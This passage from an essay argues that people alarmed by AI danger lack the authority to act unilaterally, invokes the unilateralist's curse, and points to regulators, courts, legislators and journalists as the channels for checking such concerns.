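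The difference matters because a private attacker has no authority to decide for anyone else, no duty to show the evidence to a judge, and no way to compensate people harmed by a mistake. Many people believe that AI could destroy humanity. If each of them felt entitled to act on that belief, the most alarmed or least careful would decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Someone inside an AI company who sees a serious danger can tell a regulator, a court, a legislator or a journalist, so that others can check whether the danger is real.
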